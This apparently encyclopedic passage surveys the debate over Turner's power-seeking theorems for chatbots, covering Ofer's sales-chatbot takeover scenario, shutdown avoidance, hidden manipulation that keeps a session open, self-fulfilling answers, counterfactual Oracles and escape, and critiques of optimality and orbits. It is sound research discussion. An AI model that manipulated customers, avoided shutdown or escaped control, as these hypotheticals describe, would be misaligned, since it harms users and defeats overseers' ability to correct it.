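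Some goals can still make manipulation optimal. If the reward is the amount the customer pays, the best string may well be one that deceives the customer. Turner did not dispute that such a reward function exists, but instrumental convergence is a claim about a wide range of goals. In a tree with equal branches, swapping the rewards turns any goal that favours the deceptive string into one that favours an honest string just as strongly.

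The assumption that different strings never lead to the same state has some basis in physics. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, the present arrangement of atoms determines every earlier one. A complete description of the world would then contain a record of the agent's strings, except where two different strings have exactly the same effect. However, Turner noted that reversible physics is not enough to remove the tendency if the agent observes only part of the world. Two different sequences of strings may then look the same to the agent.

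### Goals about observations and goals about actions

Turner also extended the theorems to agents that don't observe the full state, which matters for an answerer that receives only text. In this version, the agent takes actions and receives observations for a fixed number of steps, and its goal is a utility function that assigns a number to each complete history. The relabelling argument is the same, except that it shuffles the utilities of histories instead of the rewards of states. The strength of the tendency depends greatly on whether the histories include the agent's own actions.

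Turner's example is an agent that sees a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions no longer affect what it observes, so only one sequence of observations is possible. If it flips the second pixel instead, it still has 10,000 choices at each of the remaining 49 steps, which gives 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ possible sequences. Each of these can swap utilities with the single sequence that follows death. So for every utility function over observations, survival is at least as good as death in at least 10¹⁹⁶/(10¹⁹⁶ + 1) of the function's variants.

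If the utility function can also depend on the agent's actions, histories after death can differ too, because a dead agent still chooses a pixel at each step even though the choice has no visible effect. There are then 10¹⁹⁶ histories after death, the same number as after survival. Swapping the two sets shows that exactly as many variants of the utility function strictly favour dying as strictly favour surviving. Turner concluded that, in a deterministic environment, optimal behaviour for a typical goal of this kind would look like random twitching.

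The rewards on states used in the original theorems lie between these two cases. Turner compared them in a smaller version with a 2-by-2-pixel image, where a reward function on states makes the long-run average depend only on the final image. Turner counted 16 final images for a surviving agent, which gives a bound of 16/17. But an agent that must flip one pixel at every step can reach only 8 of them, because the number of black pixels alternates between odd and even, and this lowers the bound to 8/9.

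| What the goal can depend on | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after flipping the second pixel | Share of variants for which survival is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All observations | 1 | about 3 × 10²⁹ | all but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| The final state | 1 | 8 | at least 8/9 |
| All actions and observations | about 3 × 10²⁹ | about 3 × 10²⁹ | at least 1/2, with no majority for either |

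Whether an answerer tends to seek power depends on whether its observations include its own text. Suppose the help-desk system's goals depend only on the customer's messages. After "bye" the customer sends nothing, but after "more" each of the three further answers may bring a different reply, so continuing the session has a three-to-one advantage. If the conversation could continue for ten turns, with three strings to choose from at each turn and a different reply to each, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of replies, compared with a single outcome, silence, after "bye".

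Language models, however, normally read their own earlier text as part of the conversation, as in the token-level model of Rafailov and colleagues. Turner noted that when an agent's next observation includes its last action, goals about observations become goals about actions and observations. So if goals can depend on the whole log and the answerer keeps writing after the customer leaves, it has no general tendency to seek power.

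Turner expected that giving simpler goals more weight would change the exact numbers but would not create a strong tendency, because goals about actions can be very simple. This was Turner's answer to the objection that most of these goals are gibberish and that simpler ones should count for more. For example, a goal might assign 1 to every history in which the agent's tenth string is "bye" and 0 to every other history, and a similar goal exists for any string at any step. By contrast, it is harder to write a reward on the states of Pac-Man that makes circling the level counterclockwise the optimal way to begin.

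This is in tension with Turner's expectation that structured goals would still produce instrumental convergence. Both claims can be true if the goals people choose for an agent are mostly about results in the world. That condition is needed because a simple goal can also be about the agent's own text.

### When the text can end

The tree has equal branches only if the answerer can always write another string. But the token-level models that developers use in training stop at an end-of-text token or a maximum length. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) and *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating the value of partly written text, both describe these stopping conditions. Rafailov and colleagues describe the token-level model as a tree because it can never return to an earlier state, but the end-of-text token makes its branches unequal.

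Suppose the vocabulary has two ordinary tokens and an end-of-text token, and the text stops automatically after three ordinary tokens. There are fifteen possible finished texts: one with no ordinary tokens, two with one, four with two and eight with three. Choosing the end-of-text token first leaves only one of these texts possible, while choosing either ordinary token first leaves seven, so fourteen of the fifteen texts begin with an ordinary token.

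In the theorems, an end state's reward repeats forever, while a training reward usually arrives once, as in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. This doesn't affect which text is best, because without discounting the agent should write the highest-scoring text, just as an average-optimal agent would if each finished text repeated its score forever. Corollary 6.14 therefore still applies, and optimal agents tend not to end the text immediately. The later result by Turner and Tadepalli gives a bound of 14/15 of every orbit, counting ties as agreement.

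POWER follows the same pattern. With independent uniform scores and γ = 1, it is 15/16 at the start, 7/8 after one ordinary token, 3/4 after two and 1/2 once the text is finished. Each ordinary token reduces the answerer's POWER, but ending the text reduces it more. The two ordinary tokens leave the answerer with equal POWER, so the theorem implies a tendency to keep writing but not to choose either token over the other.

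The effect becomes extreme with a realistic vocabulary. With 50,000 ordinary tokens and a limit of 100 tokens per text, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ finished texts, and only about one in 50,000 stops before the limit. If developers scored texts at random, the best text would almost certainly never use the end-of-text token. Real chatbots usually stop much sooner because developers do not score at random and often prefer an answer that ends when it is complete.

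Longer answers are therefore weak evidence for the theorem. Rafailov and colleagues searched for high-scoring summaries by keeping several candidate texts at each step. When they kept more than five, the summaries became much longer and worse. They interpret this as over-optimization of the reward. That is a fault in one learned reward function, so it isn't evidence about most reward functions.

Formal POWER in this model is only the ability to produce more text. A state has high POWER if many different texts are still possible from it, including many meaningless ones. The state contains no reader for the answerer to influence and no resource for it to acquire. A tendency to avoid the end-of-text token is shutdown avoidance in the mathematical sense, but it doesn't imply a tendency to manipulate anyone.

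The same exception applies to whole conversations. If the help-desk software stops requesting strings from the answerer after "bye", the three unread endings disappear and only one end state remains. "More" is then average-optimal with probability 3/4 again, even though the state is still only text. On Turner's account of how an agent's interface determines its MDP, whether those unread endings exist depends on how the software actually works. Many chat systems generate a response only when the user sends a message, so a model in which the answerer keeps writing after the user has stopped doesn't describe them.

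### What Turner did not claim

Turner's conclusion concerned optimal policies in the string-writing model and explicitly left aside the risks from learned systems. Training might, for example, produce a system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and the tree argument gives no estimate of how likely that is or what the goal would be. (Turner later came to doubt that theorems about optimal policies are of much practical use for alignment.)

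Turner did not claim that every model of a chatbot has equal branches. When Ofer suggested that people might notice the chatbot's plan and interfere, Turner replied that a model in which people can shut the agent off no longer has the regular structure that made POWER equal. POWER and each action's probability of being optimal would then change.

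## The view that human readers bring the tendency back

Ofer agreed with Turner that POWER is equal everywhere in an endless tree with equal branches. But Ofer thought a sufficiently capable chatbot in such a tree would still seek power by manipulating people and gathering resources, because its readers live in a world where both are useful.

### The sales chatbot

In Ofer's example, a chatbot works as a salesperson, and its reward is the amount the customer pays, possibly over a long time. The example uses the Earth-like model, so the payments are part of the state. Suppose the chatbot can write a string that gets the customer to start a process that takes control of most computers connected to the internet. The process then manipulates most people on Earth by showing them certain content, so that nobody interferes. Finally, it sets the computer memory that records the customer's payments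 to the values that count as the highest total. If such a string exists, Ofer argued, every optimal policy uses either that string or others that bring in at least as much reward.

Turner called this statement vacuous because it is true of any string. If the chatbot can write "have a nice day", every optimal policy also uses either that string or others that are at least as good. Ofer accepted this but thought the example still made its point. The example depends on a further assumption, that manipulation can bring in far more money than honest selling. Suppose the help-desk firm rewards its answerer for the customer's payments. Restarting the router brings in nothing, a new cable brings in $10, and a call to the provider leads to a $40 upgrade. "More" followed by the call is then optimal. If a fourth answer at m could trick the customer into handing over card details worth $2,000, that answer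 would be optimal instead. Adding a log to the state would not change which answer is optimal, as long as the state still records the payments.

Turner also asked what the chatbot would need to protect itself from, since it sits outside the world and its strings appear there whatever happens. Ofer answered that people could stop a process the strings had started. Suppose the chatbot gets the customer to start a process that breaks into a bank and makes trillions of dollars appear as payments to the company. If somebody at the bank notices and shuts down the compromised system, the payments stop, even though the chatbot can write as many strings as before. Turner was right that events in the world cannot reduce the number of futures open to this agent. But they can make the best of those futures worse for a particular goal, so an agent with that goal has a reason to prevent them.

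Ofer did not claim that this holds for most reward functions. Any policy is optimal for some reward function, so some goals will always favour leaving the bank alone. Ofer relied on Bostrom's informal wording, in which instrumental convergence concerns "a wide range of final goals". Other goals that would give a chatbot similar reasons are easy to imagine, such as raising money for a charity or getting as many routers as possible to work. But easily imagined goals are not a random sample of all the goals that the model allows, and the dispute was about this difference.

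### A log that influences nothing

Ofer's stronger argument starts from environments where both sides expect instrumental convergence. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes an early version, about a student who describes every action in a blog that no one reads. If the state includes the blog, the possible futures again form a tree with equal branches. Ofer later replaced the blog with an "action logger", which a modeller could add to any environment, however large and complex. The logger influences nothing, and the agent faces the same dangers and opportunities as before, so Ofer could not see how adding it could abolish instrumental convergence.

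Turner objected that the logger would keep recording the agent's choices even after the agent was destroyed, which no ordinary camera could do. Ofer replied with a case in which the agent's robot body is not destroyed but sits in a sealed box and cannot affect anything outside. If the box is a small enough part of the environment, the agent might as well be dead. But the robot can still move its arm left or right, and every sequence of movements leaves the atoms in the box in a different arrangement. The branches therefore remain equal, and the robot has as much formal POWER as one that can walk around freely. The box corresponds to the disk that stores the three unread answers in the logged closing-reader example.

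The argument from physics extends this to the real world. If physics is deterministic and reversible, the present state of the world already records the agent's past actions, so the world is its own action logger. Ofer thought this plausible for any model as complex as the real world. But then answerers are not the only agents with equal branches. A robot with hands or a program that trades shares would also act in such a tree, at least for as long as it could leave some trace at every step. If equal branches showed that answerers do not tend to seek power in practice, they would show the same for nearly every other agent.

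This is a good objection to one use of Turner's result. Turner expected instrumental convergence to appear in practice, so equal POWER over complete physical states cannot by itself show that a real answerer lacks the tendency. The objection does not affect the mathematics, and Ofer accepted one limit on the argument. Once an agent can no longer influence anything, its branch has only one future and the tree is no longer regular.

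### Which goals to count

Turner replied that the logger changes which goals the theorems count, but goals that ignore the log still tend to favor avoiding shutdown. In the logged closing-reader example, "more" is average-optimal with probability 1/2 if each of the three unread endings has its own reward, and 3/4 if all three must have the same reward.

In an intermediate case, the reward for an unread ending depends only on whether the text mentions the cable. The three unread endings then have two separate rewards between them, and "more" is average-optimal with probability 3/5. In general, if the unread endings have j separate rewards, the probability is 3/(3 + j), so the advantage of keeping the session open shrinks as j grows.

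Turner and Ofer could both accept these numbers, but they disagreed about which goals to count. Turner wanted the theory to cover every reward function that someone could write over the agent's encoded states, and thought it made sense for the results to depend on the encoding. Ofer wanted to weight each reward function by the probability that we will encounter an AI system that pursues it. Ofer's weighting is more useful for predicting what real answerers will do. The two disagreed less about such predictions than their argument suggests, since Turner also expected instrumental convergence from the goals that people actually want to give an agent.

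### Favouring simple goals

Ofer proposed estimating which goals an AI system is likely to have with a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. In the usual version, a reward function whose shortest program is l bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ˡ. Ofer argued that a log is only a tiny part of a complex world, so its existence should hardly affect what most goals favour, whether one counts all goals equally or gives simple ones more weight.

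Turner was not convinced, because goals about the log can also be very simple, such as a reward of 1 if the log begins with a particular string. Ofer answered that such goals are a small minority of the goals that depend on the log, since singling out a long sequence of actions usually takes a long description. But there are also many long sequences. In a ten-turn conversation with three possible strings per turn, singling out one sequence takes about 16 bits, which lowers the weight of each such goal by a factor of about 59,000. There are 59,049 such sequences, so the combined weight of these goals stays roughly the same.

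In the logged example, the goals "the first string is 'bye'" and "the first string is 'more'" are about equally simple and favour opposite answers. "The second string mentions the cable" favours neither, because the answerer can write about the cable whether or not anyone is there to read it. Simple goals about text therefore seem to largely cancel out, while goals about the router favour "more". Suppose a share q of the total weight belongs to goals that ignore unread text and favour "more" with probability 3/4, and the remaining goals split evenly. The overall probability of "more" is then 1/2 + q/4, which is 0.55 if q is 0.2 and 0.70 if q is 0.8. On these assumptions, giving more weight to simple goals doesn't remove the tendency, but the size of the tendency depends on q, which neither Turner nor Ofer estimated.

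Rohin Shah, commenting on a later post by Turner about goals over observations, gave a more general argument that a simplicity prior would leave the conclusions much the same. For every goal that favours dying, a large number N of relabelled goals favour survival. Each relabelled goal swaps the value of the outcome after death with the value of a different outcome after survival. Shah argued that these goals are hardly more complex than the original, because a program can compute one by applying a swap and then evaluating the original goal. If so, the prior would give each of them only slightly less weight than the original, and together they would far outweigh it.

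Another commenter pointed out that the program must also specify which of the N swaps to apply, which takes about log₂ N bits. Suppose that the original goal has weight 2⁻ˡ and that the instructions for finding and applying swaps take c bits. Each relabelled goal then has a weight of at least 2⁻ˡ × 2⁻ᶜ/N, so the N relabelled goals have a combined weight of at least 2⁻ˡ × 2⁻ᶜ, which doesn't depend on N. However many more outcomes survival allows, the argument guarantees only that the goals that favour survival have at least 2⁻ᶜ times the weight of those that favour dying.

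Shah accepted this but argued instead that c is small, so goals favouring survival would at worst be slightly less probable than the others. The other commenter replied that c is not small. To find the right swaps, the program has to describe the whole environment, which would take far more than 100 bits even for a very simple environment. Even at c = 100, the guaranteed fraction is less than one part in 10³⁰. Shah then retracted the original claim, but still thought that similar results were likely in practice, although the argument for them was weaker and the effect was probably weaker too.

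Turner had proved a theorem of the same form for environments that meet the conditions of Proposition 6.9 or Theorem 6.13. There, the power-seeking goals have at least 2⁻ᶜ times the combined weight of the goals that do not favour seeking power, where c again measures the complexity of the relabelling. Turner granted that the bound seems weak but gave reasons to think that the true weight is much higher. For instance, many different relabellings would work, and power-seeking goals can have short programs of their own. The theorem does imply that some reasonably simple goals create an incentive to seek power. In a tree with equal branches, however, it gives no reason to prefer one string over another, because the relabelling works in both directions.

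### An agent outside its world

Turner's tree and Ofer's Earth-like model both place the agent outside the world it affects. Ofer did this deliberately, to avoid a problem Ofer had not resolved. If the computer that runs the agent is part of the world, the model must specify what happens when that computer is off and the agent can no longer choose. Turner agreed that this complicates matters but was fairly confident that POWER would give sensible results in an appropriate model. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner also sets aside failures of the agent's computer as not worth modelling over the periods in which developers train policies. That is reasonable for random hardware faults but less so for a reader's decision to switch the agent off, because that decision may depend on what the agent has written.

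Specialists call an agent outside its world Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised as a standard for general intelligence. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. AIXI's actions respond to what it observes, but nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) draws the same distinction in terms of programs. A decoupled agent assumes that separate programs describe it and its environment, while an embedded agent assumes that a single program describes both. Real answerers run on computers that people own, so those people can stop them.

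Adding readers who can intervene makes the branches of a tree with equal branches unequal. Suppose the help-desk answerer writes three strings, each time choosing from the same three options: advice about the router, advice about the cable, or a request for the customer's bank password. Without such readers, each first string leads to nine possible endings. Now suppose, for simplicity, that customers report the request only if it comes first, and that the firm then switches the answerer off. That branch then has one ending, while the other two still have nine each. With independent uniform rewards, the probability that asking for the password first is average-optimal falls from 1/3 to 1/19.

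In this example the tendency to avoid shutdown favours ordinary advice. But suppose the answerer had a fourth option, a message that obtained the password without alarming anyone. Sent first, that message would keep the session open just as the honest advice does, so the theorems would also imply a tendency to choose it over the blunt request. Readers who can switch an answerer off therefore create a tendency towards answers that don't make them do so, which include well-hidden manipulation as well as harmless answers.

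Treating shutdown as an end state is a makeshift solution, because it doesn't describe how an agent would reason about a world that can also copy or alter the computation that produces its choices. Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions and its observations together, as parts of one sequence. They proved that this variant can fail to learn even an environment that returns each action as the next observation, if an adversary selects the actions. A corrected version does learn deterministic environments, but they do not know whether the original variant learns to behave well in reasonable environments when it selects its own actions. Turner is confident that POWER will adapt, but this remains a conjecture while the theory of embedded agents is at this stage.

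### Incentives under one given reward

Asking what an answerer gains under a single, specified reward avoids the question of which goals to count. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) developed a method for this. A causal influence diagram shows a situation as nodes joined by arrows. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, a utility node for something the agent is trying to maximize, and a chance node for anything else. An arrow means that one node directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it makes its choice.

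Their diagram of a question-answering system has four nodes: the query, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. One arrow runs from the query to the answer because the system reads the query before answering. Another runs from the answer to the state of the world because people read the answer and act on it. The last three run from the query, the answer and the state of the world to the reward. The system is rewarded for being correct, which depends on what the user asked, what the system answered and what happened afterwards.

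Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an "intervention incentive" on a node if the highest expected reward it can get through its decisions alone is lower than the highest it could get if it also decided how that node behaves. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the node to the reward, once any arrows that bring the decision no useful information have been removed. An arrow runs directly from the state of the world to the reward, so a question-answerer may have an incentive to control the state of the world. It also has a means of doing so, because another arrow runs from its answer to the state of the world.

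An agent can have an incentive to control something without being able to control it. Everitt and colleagues note that people might wish gravity were weaker but can do little about it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) tests for both incentive and ability by looking for a chain of arrows from the decision through the node to the reward. In its example, a system recommends posts and earns reward when the user clicks. Control over the user's original opinions would be useful to the system, but its posts come too late to change them. The user's opinions after reading the posts lie on a chain from the posts to the clicks, so the system may try to shape them, for instance by stirring up strong emotions that make clicks more likely. The chain from an answer through the state of the world to the reward has the same form.

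A chain of arrows shows only that an incentive is possible. Whether the incentive exists depends on the probabilities and rewards. For example, it may be absent if customers ignore everything the answerer writes. The 2021 paper also acknowledges that the diagrams cannot compare the strength of different incentives and that the analyst has to know the causal relationships beforehand. The method also gives no results about most goals, and an incentive to influence the world need not be an incentive to gain power over it.

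### Self-fulfilling answers

The 2019 paper gives an example of a self-fulfilling answer, in which a respected question-answering system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors and other stakeholders lose confidence, the company collapses, and the system earns its reward for a correct answer. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls a prediction self-fulfilling if it matches what the forecaster believes given that the prediction has been made. The opposite is a self-defeating prediction, which *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines as a forecast that causes itself to be incorrect. For instance, a forecast of a traffic jam can keep enough drivers at home to prevent it.

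A small change to the closing-reader example makes it a case of this kind. Suppose the customer asks whether the connection will be back by tonight, and the answerer gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. If it says "no", the customer closes the session and leaves the router alone, so the connection stays down and the answer is correct. If it says "yes, if you try a few things", the customer keeps the session open and tries them, and the connection comes back with probability 0.7. The expected reward is 1 for "no" and 0.7 for "yes", so an optimal answerer says "no" and leaves the customer offline, although "yes" would probably have led to a repair.

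Here the answerer influences the world by ending the conversation. It is rewarded for being correct, and a customer who has given up is easier to predict than one who is trying out repairs. Under the power-seeking theorems, however, keeping the session open is better for most goals. So readers give this answerer a reason to steer events, as Ofer argued, but whether that reason leads it towards more options or resources depends on the reward and on how readers respond. With Ofer's sales chatbot, the string similarly affects what the customer does, which affects the payments, and there resources plausibly do help.

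### Counterfactual oracles

Stuart Armstrong proposed a design that removes the reason for giving self-fulfilling answers. In the version that the 2019 paper analyses, the operator flips a weighted coin after submitting the query. If it comes up heads, people read the answer and the system's reward is 0, whether or not the answer is correct. If it comes up tails, nobody reads the answer. A machine waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer, and gives the system a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one.

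The coin removes a different arrow in each case. When people read the answer, it affects the state of the world, but the reward is 0 whatever happens, so no arrow leads to the reward. When nobody reads it, the state of the world still affects the reward, but the arrow from the answer to the state of the world is gone. The system therefore never has both an incentive to influence the world and a way to do so. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the same idea in a single diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, and the reward depends only on the other.

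*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), another version of their *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, expresses the design in a formula. Let E be the event that nobody sees the answer o, F the quantity to be estimated, and I a variable that is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is I × S(F, o), where S is a scoring rule that gives the highest expected score for reporting the true expected value, such as −(F − o)². When E does not happen, the reward is 0 whatever the answer, so the best answer is the expected value of F given E. Since nobody reads the answer when E happens, its content cannot change that expected value.

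In the help-desk version, suppose that a customer who gets no answer tries a few things anyway, and the connection then comes back with probability 0.6. If the firm hides the answer in 1% of cases and rewards the answerer only in those cases, "yes" has an expected reward of 0.006 and "no" has an expected reward of 0.004. The answerer now says "yes", because the customer never sees the answer in the rewarded cases, so a "no" can't discourage them from trying.

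Their model of an ordinary Oracle, without this safeguard, is deliberately pessimistic. They assume that at least one of its outputs would lead to its release and that release brings it the highest possible reward, so the Oracle chooses that output. The model tests whether a design remains safe even if the Oracle wants to escape. It doesn't support the claim that most Oracles would want to, because it assumes a goal for which escape is best. The counterfactual Oracle remains safe under this assumption because it has already shut down without a reward by the time anyone reads its answer, so escape brings it no reward.

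The design requires an automatic check that cannot be manipulated and a question whose answer the check can measure. For example, an Oracle can give useful predictions about a medical treatment only if someone tries the treatment in the cases where the answer stays hidden. The operators also must not put the same question to a second Oracle when they have hidden the first one's answer. If the first Oracle predicts that they will do so, its answer will describe a world in which people have read the second Oracle's answer.

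Even when it works, a counterfactual Oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer, so the prediction can be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, each company had a fixed profit, from 0 for the weakest to 25 for the strongest. When the prediction was public, the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. A public prediction of 10.5 would have come true for that company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. With training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones.

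Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, considers this a basic flaw. People who ask a question know they will read the answer, so an answer that assumes nobody reads it describes a situation they are not in. The obvious alternative is an answer that will still be true after people read it, but there may be several. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. A reported probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make itself true, though 0.8 is unstable. Whichever number the system reports, it chooses an outcome that the founder's question left open, and a capable system could learn to choose the outcomes it prefers. Heitzig therefore proposes that the system report a set of probabilities fully determined by a rule fixed in advance. The answer would still influence its readers, but the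 system would have no choice to exploit.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, apply a related idea to all of training. Their Predictor learns from a fixed set of data to estimate how probable statements are, and it is never rewarded for the effects of its answers on the world. It may forecast those effects, but training never selects it for causing one outcome instead of another. They prove, under assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm when a safety filter checks its answers. The proof does not cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse a correct answer.

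## The view that the theorems say little about trained systems

Turner and Ofer disagreed about what an optimal answerer would write and about which goals to count. On a third view, their dispute matters little in practice, because no trained answerer follows an optimal policy and no developer picks a reward function by shuffling. Turner now holds much of this view, and the philosopher David Thorstad has defended a version of it at length.

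### Optimal policies and trained networks

In an early exchange about the theorems, a critic told Turner that it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all. The critic argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power, so studying it reveals little about systems that people can build. The critic knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but could still predict that AlphaStar, a program that plays the game, would not take over the world. Turner replied that one has to start with a simple case, as a physicist might first treat a cow as a sphere. The critic thought this simplification described something else entirely, because an optimal policy in a small model is more like a cheat sheet than a skill. Turner later conceded that the critic had been right and that not listening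 had made the research much less useful.

In 2023 Turner added a note to the post that contains the pixel-flipping example, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". The post had treated the reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, Turner wrote, reward usually determines how the training algorithm adjusts the network. The resulting system need not pursue reward, and it won't be optimal. Turner still thought the theorems could help us understand systems that plan with an internal utility function.

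An optimal policy for Ofer's sales chatbot would output a string that takes over most of the internet's computers, if such a string exists and would bring in the most money. But training reinforces replies that the network actually produces, so a string that never comes up in training has no effect on the network, however much it would earn. A trained chatbot could still learn smaller deceptions, because those that come up in training and increase payments become more common.

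### Retargetable training

Turner and Tadepalli had already answered part of this objection in 2022 by replacing optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns a choice. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a single shuffle of the setting turns every case where it favours A into a case where it favours B. Then, in every orbit (the set of all shuffled versions of a setting), the procedure favours B under at least as many settings as it favours A.

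A procedure need not be intelligent to be retargetable. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples reads a setting from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the setting is 1 and B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. A procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable. Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores rooms full of traps. An older learning algorithm, DQN, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no change to its reward could redirect it to another room. Go-Explore explores much better and is probably highly retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, and that advanced methods will therefore produce power-seeking systems for most reward functions.

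A version of the closing-reader example with imperfect training shows what their result does and doesn't imply. Suppose training teaches the answerer the best first reply 60% of the time and otherwise leaves it sending "bye". If the closed session has the highest reward, the answerer always sends "bye". If one of the other three outcomes has the highest reward, it sends "more" with probability 0.6. So 540 of the 720 reward functions in an orbit still make "more" the likelier reply, as for an optimal answerer. But averaged over the orbit, the answerer sends "more" only 45% of the time. If training succeeded less than half the time, no reward function would make "more" the likelier reply.

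Turner and Tadepalli distinguish retargetability over final outcomes from retargetability over actions, which they consider less concerning, though they do not discuss chatbots. The distinction matters for a system that only writes text. Chat training is retargetable over wording, since developers can reward polite answers or curt ones and get either. It would be retargetable over what happens to customers and their routers only if the feedback depended on those outcomes and training tried enough different replies to discover which ones lead to which outcomes. People who compare two responses on a screen don't see what happens to the router, so swapping the rewards of "restarted router" and "changed cable" changes nothing in the training data, and the theorem does not apply to those outcomes. Feedback that arrives after the customer has tried the advice would make the training data depend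 on what happened.

### Goals that fit the training data

Retargetability removes the assumption of optimality but keeps the orbit, which Thorstad also objects to. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad points out that an agent acts on the goals it has, so shuffled versions of those goals matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. In Thorstad's example, someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but it hardly makes a crime more likely. By the same reasoning, having many ways to mislead a customer doesn't make an answerer likely to do so.

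In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to count only the goals that training leaves open. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's behaviour is optimal in the states it visited during training. These reward functions can differ on what is optimal in other states. Krakovna and Kramar give the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" were both compatible with that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

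Their theorem concerns an agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it never saw in training. Changing the rewards of unseen states doesn't affect behaviour in training, so a training-compatible goal stays compatible when those rewards are shuffled. Suppose shutdown is best for some goal. In this model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can receive the rewards of some other states repeatedly by returning to them. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, swapping the reward of shutdown with that of any such state makes shutdown a bad choice. With n states of this kind, Turner and Tadepalli's bound of n/(n + 1) applies to the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown.

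Krakovna and Kramar turn this count into a probability by assuming that the agent learns a goal and that training picks it uniformly at random from the compatible set. They call these simplifying assumptions and would like later work to relax them. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that the choice is random. Suppose an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes comes across an unattended albino snake. If training does not affect what the agent does in unseen states, the chance that it leaves the snake alone is at most one half, and falls with each additional action available to the agent. But real models learn features such as theft and ownership, which carry over to new cases.

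The CoinRun result partly supports both sides. The agent learned the wrong goal from correct feedback, as Krakovna and Kramar feared. But it consistently ran to the end of the level, which is a simple extension of what it had practised. A goal drawn uniformly from all those compatible with training would usually assign unrelated rewards to the unseen states. So training can produce the wrong goal without making behaviour in new situations random, and predicting that behaviour requires knowing what the network learned.

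How the theorem applies to an answerer depends heavily on the choice of states. If the states are transcripts, no state ever recurs, because a transcript only grows, and so n is zero. The proof needs world states that the answerer can return to, such as one where the same customer writes every week and the router is working. The theorem also assumes that no training state can be reached from the new situation. If the states are transcripts, almost any new conversation meets this condition, since its exact text is unlikely to have appeared in training. But the condition is also least meaningful for transcripts, because a new complaint about a router shares most of its relevant features with old ones.

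### How an AI selects plans

In 2026 Turner extended the criticism to informal arguments that locate the danger in the set of possible plans itself. Turner coined the term "success-conditioned convergence" for the claim that most plans that achieve something very hard, such as a major scientific advance, are dangerous, and distinguished it from instrumental convergence. Turner argues that both need assumptions about "AI psychology", which includes anything that affects how an AI computes its next action.

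Facts about the world determine which plans are available and how much success a safe plan gives up. Suppose that honest advice gets the customer back online 70% of the time, and that a false warning about a cancelled account makes the customer try harder and raises this to 80%. That difference of 10 percentage points depends on how customers and routers behave. An answerer that selects the reply most likely to succeed will send the false warning, while one that first excludes false statements will send the honest advice. The list of possible replies, and how many of them are deceptive, doesn't determine which kind of answerer training has produced.

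A commenter replied that counting can still be informative. When someone closes a door between two containers of gas, the particles don't end up nearly all on one side, because almost none of their possible arrangements look like that. A door that opened and closed fast enough could in principle sort the particles, but nobody expects an ordinary door to do so. Perhaps dangerous plans similarly outnumber safe ones, and ordinary training does too little sorting to matter. Turner partly disagreed, and maintained that this would still be a claim about how we generate AI systems and not only about the space of programs. The comparison with an ordinary door seems weak, at least for answerers, because training constantly sorts replies by rewarding some over others, although it may sort them by the wrong standard.

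### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

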